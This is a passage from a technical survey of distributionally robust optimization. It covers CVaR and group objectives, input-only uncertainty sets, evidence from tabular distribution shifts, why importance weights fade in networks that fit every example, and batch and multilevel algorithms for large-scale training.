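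Suppose that half the examples have input a and half have input b. The label for a is random, so the loss there is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the loss for b is always 0.6. At α = 0.25, ordinary CVaR averages only the examples of a with loss 1, so it equals 1. An adversary who can only change the input distribution selects b, because its expected loss is 0.6 and that of a is 0.5, so the robust loss is 0.6. Training with ordinary CVaR would focus on noise that no model can predict.

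The same averaging prevents the adversary from singling out random labeling errors. If each label has a 1% chance of being wrong, regardless of the input, a classifier that always predicts the true label has an expected error of 1% on every input. Its robust error is then 1% at any α, compared with 20% for ordinary CVaR at α = 0.05. If the errors are concentrated on certain inputs, the adversary can still give those inputs more weight.

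### Why similar inputs must have similar weights

A training set usually contains each input only once, with one label. The average of a single loss is the loss itself, so the new set would reduce to the old one. When people provide the labels, one solution is to collect several for each input. Duchi and colleagues show that with m labels for each of n inputs, the error in the estimated robust loss is of order 1/(α√min(m, n)).

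For data about individuals, nobody can collect repeated outcomes, so the researchers assume instead that r(x) changes smoothly. The adversary must then give similar inputs similar weights. In the version that worked best, the weight function h satisfies

$$|h(x_i)-h(x_j)|\le S\,\|x_i-x_j\|,$$

where S limits how fast the weights can change. If one example has a high loss and its neighbors have low losses, the adversary can't raise the weight of the first without also raising the others. In the dual formula, this amounts to spreading each loss over nearby examples, at a price that grows with distance, before comparing it with the cutoff. With S = 0, all weights are equal and the method reduces to ordinary training. With no limit on S, the adversary can again weight every example separately.

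To make estimation easier, they also replace the CVaR of r(x) with the upper bound

$$\min_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(r(x)-\eta)_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

which has the same form as the formula for a chi-square ball. The proven rate at which the trained model approaches the best value of this bound is n^(−1/(d+1)) for d input features. With ten features, halving the error could take 2,048 times as much data. However, the computed objective is a valid upper bound on the robust loss up to an error of order n^(−1/4) in any dimension, and the experiments gave better results than the slower rate would suggest.

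In simulations with 50 features, the method did worse than CVaR-type training when there were 100 examples, but better than both CVaR-type and ordinary training when there were more than 1,000. Duchi and colleagues also tested the method on a word-similarity task, using 1,989 ratings by 13 people. All methods had a low average error, but on the hardest 5% of word pairs, the predictions from ordinary training were close to random. Reweighting individual examples nearly halved the error on these pairs, and reweighting inputs lowered it further.

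On COMPAS, the recidivism dataset, they split the test data by one attribute at a time and recorded the error in the worse of the two groups. The table gives the error rate for ordinary training and the change in percentage points for two robust methods with α = 0.4:

| Split by | Ordinary training | CVaR over examples | Inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 44.6% | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Black | 37.7% | +5.2 | −1.4 |
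| Hispanic | 37.5% | +7.4 | −2.1 |
| Other race | 37.9% | +6.6 | −2.6 |
| Female | 37.5% | +5.9 | −1.9 |

The improvement over CVaR on examples is large, but the improvement over ordinary training is small, and there is none for the split with the highest error. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' later finding that noise in COMPAS impairs methods that rely on individual losses.

In another experiment, Duchi and colleagues trained models on 1,500 red wines and used them to predict quality ratings for white wines. Their method had a lower error than both alternatives, on average and in the hardest part of the test data. This is encouraging, but the theoretical guarantee does not explain it, because white wines are not a subpopulation of red ones.

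### Topics and named groups

Another way to restrict the adversary is to define the subpopulations before training. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues did this for language models in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). They measured performance by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, which rose to 43 when 90% of the training text was news.

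Applying CVaR to individual sentences gave much worse results, with a perplexity above 80. The hardest sentences were often garbled, and a model that spreads its probability over garbled text predicts real reviews badly. Oren and colleagues instead sorted the sentences automatically into ten topics and let the adversary multiply each topic's share by at most 1/α. The mix of sentences within each topic stayed fixed.

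They also had to change the loss, because some topics are inherently harder to predict. Suppose that the best possible loss is 5 on news and 3 on reviews, and that the model has losses of 5.1 and 4. The adversary would choose news, although the model can hardly improve there. Subtracting the best possible loss leaves 0.1 for news and 1 for reviews, so the adversary chooses reviews instead. This is the same idea as minimizing regret. Nobody knows the best possible loss, so they estimated it for each topic with a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it.

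On the mixture with 10% reviews, topic-level CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training. It also reduced perplexity on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, by 4 points. When all the training text came from Yelp, the most cautious setting, α = 0.2, raised perplexity by about 2 points. These models are small by today's standards and the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later work on pretraining also reweights groups of text.

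If the training data include group labels, the set becomes simpler still. It contains every mixture of the named groups, and the *group objective* is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell]\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\ell],$$

where the shares q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. As before, the worst mixture is the worst single group. The objective needs no radius and no assumption about smoothness, and noisy examples within a group cannot attract extra weight. But somebody has to name the groups, and the set doesn't protect a subgroup that the labels fail to distinguish.

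Sagawa and colleagues combined this objective with stronger regularization than usual and raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. The regularization was essential because large networks can fit every training example, and therefore every group.

When group labels are missing, researchers still use CVaR over individual examples. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single α by training several networks with α values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. They treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Their ensembles recognized unfamiliar inputs better than ensembles whose members differed only in their random starting points.

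### Shifts in real tabular data

The main objection to these sets is that many real shifts change how labels depend on inputs. A set that lets only the input distribution change excludes such shifts. A set of subpopulations includes them only to the extent that hidden groups in the training data already show the new relation.

The evidence comes mainly from the study in which Liu and colleagues tested a California income model in Puerto Rico. They compared 22 methods on five datasets from the US census and traffic records, using more than 86,000 configurations. The methods included robust training, methods for fairness and for unbalanced data, and ensembles of decision trees. For each shift, they took the best model from XGBoost, a widely used tree method, and divided its drop in accuracy between the two types of shift.

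The division follows *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of an input in training and deployment, the method defines a shared distribution of inputs proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only where both probabilities are large. On these shared inputs, it compares the model's loss under the training labels with its loss under the deployment labels. The difference is due to the label relation, and the rest of the drop is due to the change in inputs. For inputs that occur in only one of the two places, no such comparison is possible.

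The table shows seven of the shifts. The last column shows how well accuracy in the training population predicts accuracy in the test population across all the configurations, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to label relation | Predictability (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
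| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

Only the shift that the researchers constructed by changing the mix of ages involved no change in the relation between features and label. In 70% of the 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, a change in that relation accounted for over 60% of the drop. These proportions may not hold for tabular data beyond the places and tasks studied, but they make it hard to treat covariate shift as the normal case.

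The last column matters for choosing a set because people usually tune α or the radius on held-out data from the training population, and in most of these cases such data are a poor guide to accuracy elsewhere. The robust methods were very sensitive to their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another. Their accuracy still fell considerably when only the age mix changed, the case where their assumptions were most plausible.

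In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets and found that tree ensembles performed well on subgroups, even compared with methods designed for robustness or fairness. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports that methods designed for robustness could narrow the gap between training and deployment accuracy, but also lowered accuracy on the training distribution.

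In the August 2025 revision of their study, Liu and colleagues enlarged the comparison to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning procedure affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius. For tabular data, these results are strong evidence that someone with limited time should first try a good tree ensemble. They are weaker evidence against any particular set, because no set can help much if the real shift lies outside it.

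### Allowing the label relation to change

Defenders of input-only sets can answer that the assumption of a fixed relation between input and label was never meant for every task. Duchi and colleagues recommend it where people assign labels by looking at the input, and they note that in predicting recidivism, unrecorded factors such as income or location may change the relation. Even for recidivism, the assumption may be reasonable for some shifts. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five standard datasets, including the recidivism dataset COMPAS, and tested them on the smallest. The models were nearly as good for the small group as models trained for it, so changes between demographic groups in these datasets are mostly covariate shifts, unlike changes between states.

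A second answer is to enlarge the set a little. Duchi and colleagues assume that an unrecorded variable C can change the expected loss for any input by at most δ:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x,C]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,\big|\le\delta.$$

The adversary's weights may then differ from a smooth function of x by an amount limited by δ. With δ = 0, only the distribution of inputs can change, and as δ grows, the set approaches the one in which every example has its own weight. In the paper's simulations, larger values of δ worked better when the hidden variable had a stronger effect. But we can't tell from the training data how strong the effect will be in deployment, and a large δ makes the method sensitive to label noise again.

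The reverse restriction fixes the distribution of inputs and lets only the distribution of labels given inputs change. If the adversary can raise the probability of a label by a factor of at most 1/α at each input, the robust loss is the CVaR at each input, averaged over inputs. In the example with inputs a and b, this gives (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8, because the random label for a now always takes the value with the higher loss. The Python library presented in *DRO* (2025) includes both kinds of restriction and the standard balls, which makes them easier to compare on the same data.

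A more direct remedy is to find out what has changed. Liu and colleagues added a census variable for English-speaking ability to the California income model. The model's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and the drop relative to its accuracy in California shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Including the variable turned much of the shift into a covariate shift, which an input-only set can cover.

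If nobody can identify the missing variable, a little labeled data from the new place may help more than a wider uncertainty set. Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation sample from the target population was very useful. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) applies this approach to 2,550 pairs of places in each of three census datasets. It represents the records using a language model and adapts the predictor to the target population, so it doesn't need a set that anticipates the shift.

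## Networks that fit every training example (from 2019)

An adversary who can only reweight the training examples can barely raise the expected loss of a model that fits all of them. If no training loss exceeds 0.001, the expected loss under any reweighting is also at most 0.001, whatever the radius of the uncertainty set. Wen, Yu and Greiner showed in 2014 that a model with zero loss on every example minimizes both the ordinary and the reweighted loss. Large neural networks often come close to zero loss on every example because they have more parameters than training examples.

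A network that fits every training example can still fail on a rare group. In the waterbird data, it can rely on the background and memorize the 56 waterbirds on land. It then misclassifies new waterbirds on land, even though its training loss is near zero in every group. Reweighting the groups therefore barely raises the loss, but a Wasserstein adversary can still raise it by altering correctly classified images.

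### Why fixed weights fade

The logistic loss never reaches exactly zero, so weights might still affect which of the many fitting classifiers training finds. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier can label the training data perfectly, training one by gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the *maximum-margin* classifier, which keeps the nearest training examples as far from its boundary as possible.

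To see what weights do, write the parameters as Ru, where R is their length and u their direction, and let mᵢ = yᵢu · xᵢ. When R is large, the logistic loss on a correctly classified example is about e^(−Rmᵢ). With a weight wᵢ, it becomes

$$w_i\,e^{-Rm_i}=\exp\Big(-R\Big(m_i-\frac{\log w_i}{R}\Big)\Big).$$

A weight above 1 therefore acts like moving the example closer to the boundary by log(wᵢ)/R. Scaling up the parameters always lowers the loss on separable data, so R keeps growing and this distance shrinks to zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the limiting direction is the same for any fixed positive weights. This is easy to check for whole-number weights, which amount to copying examples, because copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

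The effect of the weights fades slowly, however. Suppose we train a slope and an intercept from zero on a positive example at 1 and a negative one at −1, using the exponential loss e^(−m) and very small steps. If the positive example has a weight of 256, the boundary is at −0.70 when the number of steps times the learning rate equals 1, at −0.27 when that product is 1,000, and at −0.16 when it is a million. The boundary eventually approaches the maximum-margin boundary at 0. Xu and colleagues' general bound on the remaining distance falls as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the bound requires squaring t.

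They also show that weights have a lasting effect if no linear classifier can fit all the data. Some examples then keep a substantial loss, and the weights determine how the model trades off losses on different examples.

### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of importance weights also fades in real networks. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relation between the weights and that number.

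The differently weighted networks also agreed on individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings gave a test image the same label. Among runs with the same weighting but different random starting points, the figure was 78%. Voting removes some randomness from the 82% figure, but the weighting clearly had little effect. The result also held when they flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network fitted the wrong labels too.

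The same pattern appeared in paraphrase detection with BERT, a pretrained language model. But under extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT labeled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, and the weights still matter at that point.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the explanation above, because only the L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of the penalty, and nobody has a principled way to choose one based on the other. Discarding examples from one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss did not undo the change. A small replication, *Understand the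 Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found that the effect fades as training continues.

### Strong regularization and early stopping

Sagawa and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the group objective, which minimizes the loss of the worst named group. Besides the waterbird and CelebA photographs, they used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group:

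| Regularization | Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Standard | Group objective | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Ordinary | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group objective | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | Ordinary | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Early stopping | Group objective | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

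With standard regularization, every network had at least 99% training accuracy in its worst group. Making the penalty 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger for CelebA prevented the networks from fitting every example. Under ordinary training, the stronger penalty reduced accuracy on the rare, worst-performing group, to 35.7% on the Waterbirds training set, while the group objective kept it at 97.5%. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty did not help, and only early stopping did.

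A result on Waterbirds doesn't fit this account. Sagawa and colleagues write that the group objective brought no improvement under standard regularization, but on this dataset it raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points. The networks trained with and without the group objective both fit every training image, so unless the difference was chance, the weights must have influenced which of the many possible perfect fits training produced.

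The gap between training and test accuracy also remained larger for small groups. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, it was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

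On photographs, fixed weights that balanced the groups provided much of the benefit without an adversary. In a further comparison with more tuning, they reached worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for the group objective. On MultiNLI, fixed weights reached 64.8%, below ordinary training, while the group objective reached 77.7%. All of these methods relied on group labels in the validation data to choose when to stop training.

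In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With a re-weighted loss, it could tell all four apart by about step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the label data, which is about √10 times greater between the common classes than between the rare ones. Suitable loss weights make the learning times roughly equal, but training with or without them ends with the same predictions, so stopping early can preserve a benefit that later disappears.

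### A theorem for changing weights

DRO changes its weights during training, so results on fixed weights do not fully cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers much of what those results leave out. Its theorems apply to any method that chooses a weight qᵢ for each example at every step and then reduces the weighted loss. These methods include DRO with CVaR, chi-square balls or the group objective.

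The argument is simplest for linear regression with more parameters than examples. With squared loss and learning rate η, each step is

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

Whatever the example weights, each step only adds multiples of the training inputs to θ. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one θ that training can reach this way fits all the labels. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), their labels are 1 and 0, and training starts at zero. The parameters (1, 0, 0) fit both examples, but training ends at (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) under any weighting that drives the training loss to zero.

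The loss reaches zero if the learning rate is small enough and each weight settles at a positive value. CVaR can violate the second condition because it gives zero weight to examples with low loss. The conclusion still holds if all the training losses reach zero.

Very wide neural networks behave almost like linear models during training. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of a reweighted network end up within order D^(−1/4) of those from ordinary training, where D is the width of the layers. If an L2 penalty is weak enough that the average training loss still falls below a small value ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ordinary training by at most order √ε, plus the width term. A penalty must therefore noticeably worsen the fit to the training data to change the predictions much, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues.

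For classification with logistic loss, the result without a penalty covers only linear models, because a neural network's parameters would grow without limit and the linear approximation would break down. With a weak penalty, wide networks agree with a maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier is confident enough.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their results require linear or very wide networks and long training. The paper's title somewhat overstates the theorems, which concern where training ends and don't rule out gains from early stopping. Zhai and colleagues reply that in real applications such as those in *WILDS*, robust methods mostly fail to beat ordinary training even with early stopping.

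Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, proved that their robust training algorithm converges for wide networks, in the sense that it brings the gradient of the robust loss close to zero. That gradient is also close to zero for an ordinary network that fits every example, so the proof does not show that robust training improves on ordinary training.

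### Losses with polynomial tails

The cancellation of the weights depends on the exponential tail of the logistic loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, had shown that convergence to the maximum-margin direction can fail for losses with heavier tails. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, used this to make weights effective again. Above a chosen margin β, their loss is

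$$\ell(m)=\frac{1}{\big(m-(\beta-1)\big)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha>0.$$

When the parameters Ru have a large length R, the weighted sum is about R^(−α) Σ wᵢ/mᵢ^α. The factor R^(−α) is now common to every term, so a weight matters as much at the end of training as at the beginning. In the example with points at 1 and −1, with a weight of 256 and α = 1, the positive example's margin is 256^(1/3) times the negative one's, or about 6.3 times as large, and the boundary settles at −0.73.

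If one class is τ times as common as the other, the standard correction gives the rare class a weight of τ, which is too small because of the cube root. Wang and colleagues prove that in a model with two clusters of data, a weight of about τ³ makes the test error go to zero as the data and the dimension grow in a suitable way. In the same model, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

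The proofs cover only linear classifiers, so the experiments with neural networks matter more for practice. Wang and colleagues trained on 2% of CelebA, with only 33 images in the smallest group, until the networks fitted all the training data:

| Training | Worst group | Average over balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, weighted | 43.1% | 79.3% |
| Polynomial tail, weighted | 53.3% | 82.4% |
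| Cross-entropy, group objective | 60.4% | 84.8% |
| Polynomial tail, group objective | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Cross-entropy, equal-sized groups | 72.1% | 82.3% |

The new polynomial loss helped with both fixed weights and the group objective. But the highest worst-group accuracy came from discarding images until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 132 of the 3,255 images. That result has a standard error of 8.6 points, so its lead is uncertain. Weighted cross-entropy with early stopping reached a balanced accuracy of 84.9%, higher than the weighted polynomial loss reached when training continued to the end. Wang and colleagues are right that weights can still help when a network fits every example, but their loss has no clear advantage over simpler remedies.

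### Models that never reach zero loss

Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times, and even a perfect predictor would often be uncertain of the next word, so their losses stay well above zero. Xu and colleagues' result for data that no linear classifier can fit is therefore more relevant to language models than the maximum-margin theorem, although their result does not cover such networks.

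Weights can matter in pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven times as much general-knowledge text as mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, without changing the training text, raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 31.4% to 32.3%. Even larger weights improved mathematics further but eventually lowered the knowledge score, a trade-off that a network fitting every training example would not face.

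These results do not show that an adversary would choose good weights. Li and colleagues' automatic rule sets each weight in proportion to one over the square root of the loss, so a domain with four times the loss gets half the weight, whereas a DRO adversary would give it more. In experiments with GPT-2, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that some tokens keep a high loss throughout pretraining, and that putting large weights on them late in training mainly adds noise. An adversary in pretraining therefore has plenty of high losses to upweight, but many of them may come from text that no model can predict.

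Fine-tuning on a small dataset can bring back the original difficulty if it continues for many passes. Keeping the network's features fixed and retraining only the last layer can avoid this, because there may then be fewer trainable parameters than examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose loss weights in that setting.

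## Algorithms for large datasets and models (from 2020)

Large models are ordinarily trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step draws a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. This works because the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. The robust loss lacks this property, because an example's weight depends on how its loss compares with all the others, and an adversary restricted to a batch has fewer high-loss examples to choose from.

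### Why small batches understate the worst case

For the losses 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, CVaR at α = 0.4 is 2. If each training step draws two of the five examples, the worst 40% of the pair is less than one example, so the adversary puts all the weight on the worse one. Of the ten possible pairs, four contain the loss of 3, five have a highest loss of 1, and one consists of two zeros. The average CVaR is therefore (4 × 3 + 5 × 1)/10 = 1.7. The average gradient is also wrong, because the example with a loss of 3 gets 40% of the weight instead of the 50% it gets on the full data, and each zero gets 5% instead of none.

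The error never goes the other way. In the dual formula, CVaR is the smallest value that an average over examples can take as the cutoff τ varies. The full dataset has to use a single cutoff, but each batch uses whichever cutoff makes its own value smallest, so the batch values cannot average more than the true one. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the bias to this exchange of minimum and average and work out how fast it shrinks. For losses between 0 and B and batches of m examples, the average shortfall is at most of order

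$$\frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha m}}\ \text{ for CVaR},\qquad B\sqrt{\frac{(1+\rho)\log m}{m}}\ \text{ for a chi-square ball},\qquad \frac{B^2}{\lambda m}\ \text{ for a chi-square penalty}.$$

The penalty replaces the radius with a fixed price λ, so that the adversary maximizes the expected loss minus λ times the divergence.

These rates are nearly the best possible when the loss takes only two values. Suppose a tenth of the examples have a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, so that CVaR at α = 0.1 is 1. With batches of 10, the average CVaR is 0.65, because 35% of batches contain no example with a loss of 1. It rises to 0.88 for batches of 100 and 0.96 for batches of 1,000. When losses are spread out without large gaps, the bias falls as 1/m for every uncertainty set that Levy and colleagues consider.

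### Three earlier routes

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to compute all n losses at every step and find the adversary's exact weights. For convex losses, this brings the robust loss within ε of its minimum in about 1/ε² steps, where ε is now the target accuracy, not a radius. Each step needs a gradient for every example, so the total is of order n/ε² gradients, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary SGD.

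SGD can also minimize the dual formula directly, with τ as one more parameter. For CVaR, the dual objective is a plain average over examples, so batch gradients are unbiased. But only examples whose loss exceeds τ contribute to the model's gradient, each multiplied by 1/α, and the resulting noise raises the proven bound on the number of gradient evaluations to 1/(α²ε²). For a chi-square ball, the formula also divides by the multiplier λ, so a single example can produce an enormous gradient as λ approaches zero. Namkoong and Duchi (2016), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, report that SGD failed on this objective in extensive simulations, even when they kept λ above a slowly shrinking bound.

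Their own method is *primal-dual*, meaning it updates the model and the adversary's weights in turn. It stores a weight for every training example and draws one example at a time with probability equal to its weight. The learner takes a gradient step on that example. The adversary divides the example's loss by its probability and counts all other losses as zero, which gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the full list of losses. The adversary then adjusts the weights and projects them back into the ball. A naive projection takes time proportional to n, but for the chi-square ball a balanced search tree reduces this to order log n. On about 724,000 Reuters documents, the method quickly came within about 2% of the lowest robust loss, although full-batch gradient descent eventually got closer.

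Namkoong and Duchi designed the method for a radius of ρ/n, which covers sampling error. At that radius, it needs about as many steps as ordinary SGD. For a fixed radius ρ, the bound on the number of steps grows to ρn/ε², which is no better than computing every loss at every step when ρ is 1 or more.

### Batches and multilevel estimates

Levy and colleagues accept the bias and control its size. Their batch algorithm draws m examples, computes their losses, solves the adversary's problem within the batch, and takes a step along the weighted gradient. Solving the adversary's problem takes time of order m log m, which is small compared with the time needed to compute the gradients. For CVaR, the step averages the gradients of the fraction α of the batch with the highest losses. Kawaguchi and Lu had already proposed training on the examples with the k highest losses in each batch, without connecting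 it to CVaR.

For CVaR and the chi-square penalty, the variance of the batch gradient falls as 1/m, where m is the batch size. An accelerated form of SGD can therefore take fewer, larger steps on larger batches for about the same total work. Bias is the obstacle in theory, because guaranteeing an error of ε for CVaR in the worst case requires m to be of order B²/(αε²). For B = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is 100,000 examples per step, ignoring constant factors.

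Their second algorithm, based on *multilevel Monte Carlo*, gets the small bias of a large batch from a few examples. It starts with the gradient g₀ on a small batch of m₀ examples and adds a random correction. The algorithm draws a number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a limit. It then draws a batch of 2^J · m₀ examples and computes

$$g_0+\frac{1}{\Pr(J)}\Big[g_{\text{whole}}-\tfrac12\big(g_{\text{first half}}+g_{\text{second half}}\big)\Big].$$

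The bracket estimates how much the gradient changes when the batch size doubles. Dividing by the probability of J compensates for how rarely the larger sizes occur, so on average the changes from all the doublings add up and the estimate equals the gradient for the largest batch. With m₀ = 10 and a limit of J = 10, the estimate has the bias of a batch of 10,240 but uses 110 examples on average.

The table compares the number of gradients that each method needs for convex losses with bounded slope and range, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

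| Method | CVaR | Chi-square penalty | Chi-square ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full batch | n/ε² | n/ε² | n/ε² |
| SGD on the dual formula | 1/(α²ε²) | 1/(λ²ε²) | no guarantee |
| Multilevel | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | ρ/ε³ |
| Lower bound for any method | 1/(αε²) | 1/(λε²) | ρ/ε² |

The multilevel counts do not depend on the number of training examples or parameters. For CVaR, the count is 1/α times that of ordinary training, which makes sense because only a fraction α of the examples affects the objective. The lower bounds show that no method that learns about the loss by sampling examples can improve on the first two columns by more than logarithmic factors.

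The chi-square ball is harder because the variance of its batch gradient need not shrink as the batch grows. Levy and colleagues instead minimize the penalized loss plus λρ over both the model and λ. They divide the range of λ into intervals whose ends differ by a factor of two, solve the problem on each and keep the best model. They leave open whether ρ/ε³ can be improved. They also point out that nobody knows the right ρ in practice, so it often makes sense to train with a fixed λ chosen using validation data.

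### Digits and ImageNet

Levy and colleagues tested the algorithms on 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones, and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In both cases they trained only a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, which keeps the problem convex. The table shows how many passes through the data and how many minutes each method took to come within 2% of the best value of the chi-square penalty objective:

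| Examples per step | ImageNet passes | ImageNet minutes | Digits passes | Digits minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 850 | not reached | – |
| 50 | 5 | 116 | 107 | 24 |
| 500 | 5 | 29 | 104 | 5.8 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 | 131 | 4.4 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 50 | – | – |
| All | 180 | 380 | 1,680 | 37 |
| Multilevel, m₀ = 10 | not reached | – | not reached | – |

Across the three objectives, full-batch training needed 27 to 36 times as much work as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as much on digits. This reduction is large, but far smaller than the factor of 10,000 between the worst-case counts for a million examples, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

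Levy and colleagues describe the bias as negligible for batches as small as 10. That description fits the ImageNet results better than the digit results, where batches of 10 missed the 2% target for the penalty and left a visible bias for the chi-square ball. Still, small batches did much better than the bounds suggest. The bias in the loss was about as large as predicted, but the models that minimized the batch objective were closer to the true solutions than expected. A batch objective still ranks good models correctly if it understates their robust losses by similar amounts.

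The theoretically optimal multilevel method was the slowest to converge. With a limit of J = 10, it multiplies the gradient correction for a rare large batch by up to 512, and the resulting noise did more harm than the bias the correction removed. The practical rule is to solve the adversary's problem within each batch and to use batches of a few hundred or more.

On digits, the robust models' loss in the worst subgroup was 17.5% to 27% lower than after ordinary training with a tuned penalty on the weights, and their average performance was almost as good. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10%.

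### Losses that are not convex

For neural networks, no practical method is guaranteed to find the minimum, so theorems are instead about reaching a point where the gradient of the robust loss has length at most ε. Even this is harder than in ordinary training. The chi-square dual formula squares the loss, which can greatly increase its curvature. The loss x² has a curvature of 2 everywhere, but half its square, x⁴/2, has a curvature of 6 at x = 1 and 600 at x = 10. The noise in the gradient also grows without limit. A step size that is safe in one region can be far too large in another.

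*Non-convex Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that the curvature and the noise grow at most in proportion to the gradient. Ordinary SGD takes its longest steps where the gradient is large, which is where the objective may curve most. The paper's algorithm instead averages recent gradients and takes a step of fixed length in that direction. It needs about 1/ε⁴ gradients, the same order as ordinary training on a smooth non-convex loss. It adds only the cutoff and a division by the length of the averaged gradient. The theorem applies to a divergence penalty whose conjugate f\* has a slope that changes at a limited rate. This includes the chi-square divergence but not KL, whose conjugate is exponential.

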